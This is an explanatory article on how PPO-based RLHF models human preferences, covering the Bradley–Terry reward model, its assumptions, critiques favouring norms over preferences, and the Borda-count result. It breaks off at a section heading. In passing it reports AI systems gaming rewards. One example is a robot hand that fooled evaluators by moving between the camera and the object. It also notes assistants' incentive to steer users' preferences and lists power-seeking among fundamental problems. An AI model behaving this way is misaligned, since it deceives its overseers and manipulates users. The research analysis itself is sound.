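# Critiques of how PPO-based RLHF models human preferences, and the alternatives proposed

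## How PPO-based RLHF works and what it assumes about people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before this training, the model has learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from answering a question well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score for answers, called the reward, and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. The best-known early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step.

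PPO-based RLHF uses a statistical model of how people choose to turn their choices between responses into scores. Critics argue that this model misdescribes people, or that nobody has shown it to be right, and they have proposed other training objectives. Their arguments are easier to judge if we distinguish the model of human preference from the algorithm that optimises against it and from the source of the judgements, which may be paid contractors, ordinary users or another AI system.

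### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of PPO-based RLHF that later work usually treats as standard. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. A language model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, written π_ref, and all the later steps start from it.

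The next step is to collect comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A single ranking yields many comparisons, with 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers. Ranking also avoids the need for numerical scores, such as marks out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

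The third step fits a reward model to those comparisons. This is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out one number, r(x, y). The data contain no such numbers, only records of which answer won. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their scores:

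P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person picks A. A score gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood:

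loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the contractor also chose A, the loss on that pair is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the contractor chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the other direction almost three times as strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

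In the last step the policy trains against the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts that need no human labels. The goal is a high reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the policy π generates the answers y. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over those answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger weight β penalizes divergence more heavily, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

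Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the KL penalty. It preserves variety in the answers. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text on which the reward model has been tested, since a reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike anything people compared. In their experiments on writing style, labellers judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

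This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a line: substituting this expression turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same. So the trained model is the old model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

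The size of β strongly affects the policy. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is exactly how often people choose it. At β = 0.1, the odds of giving that answer rise to e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, on rewards rescaled to a variance of 1. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the effect runs in the same direction. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the policy.

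### What PPO adds

PPO approaches that optimum by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely. A single score for a whole answer gives little information about which words raised or lowered it. PPO therefore trains a value network alongside the policy to predict, from an unfinished answer, the reward the finished one will get. Words get a positive "advantage" if the outcome is better than predicted and a negative one if it is worse.

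Large steps on such noisy estimates can wreck a policy. The remedy in Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is to clip the update. Let ρ be a word's probability under the policy now in training divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), typically with ε = 0.2

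If a helpful word had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it, the objective stops rising once that probability passes 12%. For a harmful word, it stops rising once the probability falls below 8%. Changes in the wrong direction still lower the objective by the full amount. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

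PPO's clip limits how far one update can move the policy from its previous version, while the KL penalty limits how far the whole run can move it from the reference policy. Because the two limits are separate, a method can drop the clip and keep the KL penalty.

Running PPO on a language model involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and the value network, which for InstructGPT began as a copy of the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this burden, PPO's instability and its need for careful tuning among the reasons researchers looked for replacements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network.

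### Origins

The formula for choices is much older than the rest of the method. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929, calling the scores "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with formalising it in 1952. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other.

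Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined this formula with modern reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. Comparisons covering less than 1% of the agent's activity were enough to teach it most of the tasks. PPO had not yet been published, and the team used two older algorithms. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using PPO to train GPT-2. They found that 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple matters of style, such as continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description.

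InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 to whatever customers typed in. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons at equal size, and even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters won most comparisons. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Any critique of the assumptions below has to account for the fact that a method can rest on a crude picture of people and still greatly improve a model in those people's own judgment.

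### The assumptions

The mathematical argument that the trained model will reflect what people want depends on six assumptions. One can be false while the others are true.

1. Each answer has one score, which settles all its comparisons. This assumption enters with the reward model, because its output is a single number. Fang and colleagues show how much it leaves out by counting parameters. Among n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model has n − 1 free numbers to reproduce them. For ten answers that means 45 probabilities from 9 numbers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise calls the single reward a strong restriction on the structure of preferences. A single score also implies that any two answers are comparable. Contractors in the 2017 experiments could mark two clips as incomparable, and Christiano and colleagues then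 left the pair out of the data. The usual defence of a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947: if preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent (in a technical sense), one utility function represents them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, replies that essentially none of these conditions holds for the people who label answers.

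2. The noise in people's choices is logistic. People do not always pick the answer with the higher score, and the training loss contains a precise claim about how often they fail to. One way to derive it is to imagine that a person adds a random error to each score, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the higher total. Normally distributed errors would give a different model, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Economists know the logistic version well: as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the reward model's loss is the maximum-likelihood fit of a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two alternatives. The shape of the curve matters because it converts percentages into reward. A 90% preference becomes a gap of 2.2, a 99% preference a gap of 4.6, and a unanimous one an infinite gap. Christiano and colleagues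 did not trust the curve at its ends. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time however obvious the choice, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. The InstructGPT loss has no such allowance.

3. Choices are transitive and do not depend on what else is on offer. Both properties follow from the Bradley–Terry formula. If A beats B with a 73% chance and B beats C with a 73% chance, the gaps add up to 2 and A must beat C with an 88% chance. A pattern like rock, paper, scissors is impossible, and a reward model trained evenly on one will give all three answers the same score. Independence from other options matters when labellers see several answers at once, because the InstructGPT pipeline cuts a ranking of up to nine answers into pairs and treats each pair as if the other answers had not been there. The textbook counterexample concerns a commuter who is indifferent between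 a car and a red bus. Add a blue bus, identical except for its colour, and the multi-option form of the model predicts one third for each vehicle, although a real commuter would probably go on taking the car half the time.

4. All annotators share one reward. The pipeline pools everyone's comparisons and fits one function to them, so it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as error, as Halpern and colleagues put it. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The data look the same as those from one hesitant person repeated many times, and the fitted gap is 0.4 either way. (When people do differ, the fitted reward tends to rank answers by their Borda score, the average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.) InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Identical people with logistic noise would agree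 at that rate on pairs with a gap of about 1.6, but so would people with firm and conflicting tastes, so the agreement rate cannot decide the matter. A better test came from splitting the contractors into five groups. Reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Within this pool, then, a good deal was shared. The pool was small, though, and had passed a screening test, and it consisted mostly of English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues themselves write that they aligned the model to this group and not to humanity at large.

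5. People's choices are informed and stable, and they indicate what is good. This assumption belongs to the collection of comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide part of it into two claims: that a person has a preference about the answer at all, and that the labelling task captures it. They accept both as a fair approximation where people understand the criterion alike, hold settled views and face an interface that does not distort them, which probably covers many comparisons with a clear winner. Even then the choice may track the wrong thing. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model had learned to copy. Whole sentences lifted from the source made up 71% of its output for Reddit and 98%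 for news. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copied text because it was quick, and concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Nor were InstructGPT's contractors the people who had asked the questions, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

6. Expected reward is the right thing to maximise. This is the premise of the last step. The reward model learns how reliably people tell two answers apart, and the objective then treats that quantity as how much better one answer is. The two can come apart. Suppose 95% of labellers choose the version of a medical answer without a spelling mistake, and only 60% notice which version has the correct dose. The first gap is 2.9 and the second is 0.4, so the policy gains about seven times as much from fixing the spelling.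 Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this kind of slippage to the method's mixed ancestry. Costs in engineering, rewards in reinforcement learning and preferences in economics are different sorts of thing, and RLHF uses them as if they were one. Lambert adds a narrower point: the reward model trains to predict choices correctly, and a model that is better at this need not lead to a better policy.

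None of the six assumptions is specific to PPO. It accepts any numerical reward, whether that comes from a game score, a robot's speed or a network fitted to human choices, and Christiano and colleagues noted that once the reward is in place one can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". Replacing PPO with another optimiser, while keeping the same data and objective, changes none of the six assumptions. Even DPO, which removes the separate reward model, keeps the Bradley–Terry model in its loss, as Raheja and Pochhi observe. Changing the source of the judgements, say from contractors to an AI judge, mainly affects the fourth and fifth assumptions and does not change the form of the reward. Most of the critique of "PPO-based RLHF" is therefore about the reward and the comparisons behind it. The optimiser's strength still matters, because optimising a policy harder against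 a mistaken reward makes the mistake more visible.

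## The conceptual case against preferences as the target of training

Even a reward model that predicted every labeller's choice perfectly would leave open whether those choices are the right thing to train towards. Philosophers and economists argued about that question long before language models existed, and the argument needs no dataset. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the case against at length. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

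1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much they prefer it.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and AI systems should meet this standard.
3. To align an AI system with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
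4. To align it with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences.

RLHF, as its developers usually describe it, adopts all four. It fits a utility-like score to people's choices, maximises the expected score, and pools the choices of many labellers.

These views are common in the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. The sample favours that result because it consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, including the 2017 Atari experiments and the InstructGPT paper, and RLHF maximises a reward by construction, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Their readers also agreed only modestly on whether a paper defines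 values. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22. The survey is fair evidence that preferentism is the default in this literature, but it doesn't show whether preferentism is a mistake.

### The objections

The usual model of an imperfect chooser is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of picking an option c is proportional to exp(η · U(c)), where U is utility and η is how sharply choices follow it. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward equal to η · U. Boltzmann rationality allows for random errors, but psychologists have also found many systematic ones. People judge the same option differently when its description changes, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and keep their estimates too close to the first number they saw. More data averages out the random errors but does not remove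 the systematic ones.

Reversing the signs of both η and U leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no one can even tell from choices alone whether a person nearly always picks what they like best or has the opposite tastes and nearly always picks what they like least. The second explanation is implausible, but rejecting it requires knowledge from outside the data. Tan and colleagues propose supplying such knowledge by modelling mistakes as the result of limited time and attention, so that a decision made after long thought counts for more than a quick one.

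Even someone who never made mistakes might have preferences that no single number can represent. Suppose a person must choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the matter, but it may well not. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A reward model can't represent such a gap because it gives each option one number, and for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. Scoring each value separately, or giving each option a range of scores, would leave some pairs unranked.

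People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. In Tan and colleagues' model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, weighs those standards against one another as far as the situation allows, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. Two labellers may both prefer the shorter of two medical answers, one because it is clear and the other because it leaves out an alarming statistic. Their recorded choices are identical, but they would disagree about the next answer, and the data don't show whose reason a model should follow.

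A person's preferences change with the setting and over a lifetime. When they change only because the person has learned more, a system can aim for the informed preference. The right target is less clear when tastes drift, or when someone has come to want less because little was available. Because "the person's preferences" is not a definite target in these cases, Tan and colleagues reject the third thesis for any system that serves someone over a long period. They also see a danger when the system itself can change preferences, since an assistant that is rewarded across many conversations has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Standard RLHF largely avoids this incentive because it treats each complete answer as a single action and scores it separately.

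Tan and colleagues challenge the second thesis by denying that rationality requires a complete ranking of outcomes. The standard argument for this requirement is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. This is a good reason to avoid cycles but a weaker reason to avoid gaps in the ranking, because an agent with gaps can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023. Expected utility theory also places no limit on what people may want, so even a sadist meets its standard if their preferences are consistent.

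The fourth thesis also raises the question of which preferences to combine. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but they might not think it right once they had considered the authors. Asking more users what they would enjoy does not show what they would think right.

### What utility theory requires, and what comparisons can check

Lambert and colleagues trace the idea that one number can represent preferences back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. In their account, the idea then developed through Jeremy Bentham and Frank Ramsey to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. RLHF inherits from this history the assumptions that preferences exist and that one can quantify and measure any of them. Reinforcement learning added a third assumption, that a higher reward means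 better behaviour. Economists have disputed the first two. Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish not to want it, but a record of the smoker's choices shows only the first preference.

The theorem is about lotteries, which yield each outcome with a known probability, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
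- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: whoever prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

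Ordinary comparison data test almost none of these axioms. A forced choice cannot reveal a violation of completeness, because a labeller with no view must still pick an answer. Adding a "tie" button does not solve this, because a tie could mean either that the labeller is indifferent or that they cannot compare the answers. Transitivity is testable in principle if the same person separately judges all three pairs among three answers, and psychologists have run such tests. But InstructGPT's labellers produced rankings, which cannot contain cycles, and datasets with one pair per prompt contain no triples to check. Continuity and independence concern preferences between lotteries, so comparisons between two finished texts do not test them.

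The missing lotteries matter because a policy is a lottery over answers. Suppose people choose an excellent answer over a mediocre one 73% of the time, and the mediocre one over a dangerous one 73% of the time because the danger is easy to miss. The Bradley–Terry scores are then 2, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the excellent answer half the time and the dangerous one half the time has an average reward of 1, the same as a policy that always gives the mediocre answer. Many people would refuse that gamble, but the comparisons did not include it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the distances between utilities come from the gambles a person would accept. RLHF instead derives them from how often people pick one answer over another, so the theorem does not justify maximising average reward.

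### Axioms chosen in advance

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) propose that developers deal with people's inconsistency by choosing axioms first and requiring the data to satisfy them. Their main example is transitivity. People accept it as a rule but violate it in experiments, especially when there are many options, which suggests that they have lost track and that a system that copied their cyclic preferences would copy a mistake. One remedy is to fill in the preferences that a person's answers already imply. After "A over B" and "B over C", the program records "A over C" and never asks about that pair.

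The Bradley–Terry model already imposes transitivity, so on this point it is closer to what Rodemann and colleagues want than a faithful record of behaviour would be. A critic who objects that the model misdescribes people therefore also has to show that accurate description is the right goal.

Their statistical argument covers more than transitivity. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for labellers who differ from users, a habit of picking the first answer shown, or unrecorded influences. The people who judge a new model have also read the previous model's answers, which may have changed what they expect.

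The supporting experiment is weaker. It compares two ways of choosing words from GPT-2's predictions. One method scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to human writing, while the other scored higher on a measure defined in advance that combines coherence and variety. 66% of human evaluators also found the second method's text more coherent. But similarity to human writing is a different target from people's comparisons, and the experiment relied on the evaluators' preferences to decide which measure was right. Consistency axioms such as transitivity also don't determine which answers are better, for example whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one.

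### Which problems a better version of RLHF could fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort 23 problems into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome.

| Part of the method | Tractable | Fundamental |
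|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative labellers; labellers' harmful biases; sabotage by a labeller; careless mistakes; missing information; skewed selection of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; people can be misled; cost against quality; richness against efficiency of feedback |
| Reward model | Difficulty and cost of evaluating it | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward cannot represent a diverse society; wrong generalisation from correct labels; exploitation of an imperfect reward |
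| Policy | Difficult optimisation; vulnerability to attack; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data as both change; balancing efficiency against overfitting | None |

One example of what they mean by a tractable problem is a robot hand that learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object. Evaluators saw only flat images of the hand, so better views would help.

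Casper and colleagues call the line between tractable and fundamental problems with RLHF soft. They class the difficulty of expressing one person's values as fundamental but borderline, because better models of people would reduce it. They regard the difficulty of representing a diverse society's values as a limit of AI alignment in general.

The trade-off between rich and efficient feedback also affects preference comparisons, which show which option won but not by how much. In one example, evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. B has the higher average value, 4 against 1, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

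Most of the other fundamental problems would remain if training targeted something other than preferences. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Evaluators judging the same summaries against a written standard of accuracy could miss those errors too.

### Norms in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues propose training each system to meet the norms of its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. In their view, a good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. It helps people understand choices between options they cannot compare, and leaves the decision to them. It allows a person's values to change without manipulating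 them, and it refuses to harm others. The people affected should negotiate these norms, an approach that Tan and colleagues call contractualist.

Training could still look much like RLHF, with people judging whether answers meet the standard, or it could use written principles such as a constitution. The two approaches differ when people's choices conflict with the standard. Suppose a patient asks whether to have a risky operation, and labellers prefer the answer that confidently recommends it. That answer is better by definition if preferences are the target, but a developer who treats preferences as evidence about what a good assistant does can decide that the labellers were wrong and that the assistant should have explained both options. The developer can also give some people's judgements more weight. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over copying, and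 that the people most exposed to a harm might judge it.

### Replies

Defenders of RLHF can answer that preferences were only ever evidence, and Tan and colleagues largely agree. InstructGPT's labellers judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not what they wanted for themselves. In such a pipeline, Tan and colleagues write, "preferences merely serve as data", and the mistake is to describe the result as alignment with someone's preferences.

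That concession makes only part of the dispute a matter of description. A court that treats testimony as evidence can disbelieve a witness, but a policy in training has no way to reject the reward model's mistaken scores. The KL penalty weakens the effect of correct and mistaken scores alike. Preferences can function as evidence only if something outside the score, such as a fixed rule or an independent test of accuracy, can overrule it. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, for example, the researchers needed their own idea of a good summary to see that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

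Another defence, which the critics accept within limits, is that a false model can still be useful. Tan and colleagues call rational choice theory "wildly successful" and note that a reward function gives guidance in new situations, which a list of comparisons does not. They accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Rodemann and colleagues grant that preference training can work well where the goal is good prediction, and cite InstructGPT. For some questions there may be no better target. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where neither is correct and the choice depends on the reader's taste.

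The objection therefore depends on the scope of the system, and a chatbot is a hard case because the same model handles grocery lists and questions about emigration. The evidence of usefulness is also limited, because labellers' preference for InstructGPT's answers measures human approval, which is what the model was trained to obtain. Casper and colleagues warn that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, failures in the two tend to coincide.

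Norms are also difficult to use as a target, because people who disagree must choose them. Tan and colleagues reply that a developer can use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that each group can run its own system where that system barely affects others. They also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible, but principles may be easier to accept because they leave the hard cases undecided. A developer must also estimate what people would hypothetically agree to, and would need evidence that includes what they actually choose and object to.

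Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that written norms escape incommensurability. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a system instructed to be both must prioritize one, and the instruction does not determine which. Scoring each value separately only postpones the problem, since the system must eventually choose one action. A conversational assistant can partly avoid the problem by laying out the options and letting the user decide, but an agent that works alone for hours cannot keep asking the user.

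Spizzirri directs this argument at specifications that nobody revises, and accepts fixed ones for bounded tools under outside supervision. Any decision-maker with more than one value, including a human judge, has difficulty applying conflicting principles, so this difficulty is a better reason to revise norms than to go back to a reward. A reward model settles the same conflicts through its scores, which leaves the people affected with no text to read and dispute.

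## What a single reward model learns when its assumptions fail

When people disagree, or when no single scale fits their choices, a reward model still gives every answer one score. Researchers have shown that, in the simplest case, these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the comparisons and assume nothing about the people who made them. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss splits into two parts:

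loss = constant + average over compared pairs of KL(actual choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability)

Training can only reduce the second part, so it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. With enough data, this model will match the actual choice probabilities if some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise will only approximate them. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the nearest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that model, but the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

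They also state that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are statistically independent. A developer can arrange this by drawing winners from a good model and losers from a bad one. Editing a bad answer to produce the good one breaks the independence, which is a reason to suspect that Bradley–Terry doesn't fit.

### The Borda theorem

For one prompt and a fixed set of answers, the fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda scores if the choice probabilities for every pair are known, all pairs count equally, and each answer can have any score. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the set.

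The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z) = Borda(y)

Here z runs over the whole set, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The model may mispredict individual pairs, but each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over opponents, equals its actual win rate. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper and the theorem, in nearly this form, to a 2009 paper on voting.

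A small example shows how this differs from majority rule. Three annotators rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. But A wins 3 comparisons against B and 3 against C, for 6 Borda points, while B wins 2 against A and all 5 against C, for 7. C wins only 2. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of answers, and calls the result counterintuitive.

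| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three pairs wrong and reverses the preference in the first. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer B about 95% of the time, although three in five annotators prefer A.

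Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of people rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, arises even though each person is consistent. As with rock, paper, scissors, the fitted reward gives all three answers the same score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that even with three labellers a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Such results depend on how much preferences vary, and people who share standards will produce fewer cycles. A cycle among mediocre answers does no harm if another answer beats them all. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a score, is partly a response to cycles.

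### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extends the theorem beyond disagreement between annotators. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was using, or a momentary lapse of attention. The utility u(a, z) of answer a depends on a hidden variable z. The data show only how often a beats b when z varies at random, and the fitted reward again ranks answers by Borda score.

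Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although low-income students would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose.

The fitted reward can contradict both majority opinion and average utility even when those two agree on every pair. In the five-annotator example, suppose the three annotators value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The average utilities are then 6, 1.4 and 0.4, in the same order as the majority preferences, but the fitted reward still puts B first.

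Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that an answer's Borda score equals its percentile among all the answers in each hidden context, averaged over those contexts. A person's best answer gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better than the next or would change their life. Ignoring intensity hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous to follow.

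The fitted ranking matches average utility when the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary carelessness may meet this condition, but differences in values don't, because some answers divide people much more than others. In general, no method can recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with only two answers and two annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry model, any algorithm's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Researchers measure the resulting loss of utility as distortion.

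Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three annotators who like A falsely rank C above B, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. To do this, they need to know roughly how others will vote. Paid contractors seldom know that, but an organised group of users might.

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when a beats b is

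−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. The spread represents disagreement in the data, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow.

They tested both versions on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The test counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model did so 52% of the time when trained only on the helpfulness data, 4% when trained only on the harmlessness data, and 25% when trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The distributional models were not given the criterion used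 for each comparison, but their scores still indicated that information was missing. The answers explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for the two halves, but 0.53 for the mixture.

To use this information, the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. The version with a fixed list of scores then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. All of the gain came from the cautious scoring, because the same model scored by its average preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Cautious scoring suits jailbreaks, where failing one of the two criteria should be enough to reject an answer, but on political or artistic questions it would penalise any answer people disagree about.

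### Alternatives that should not matter

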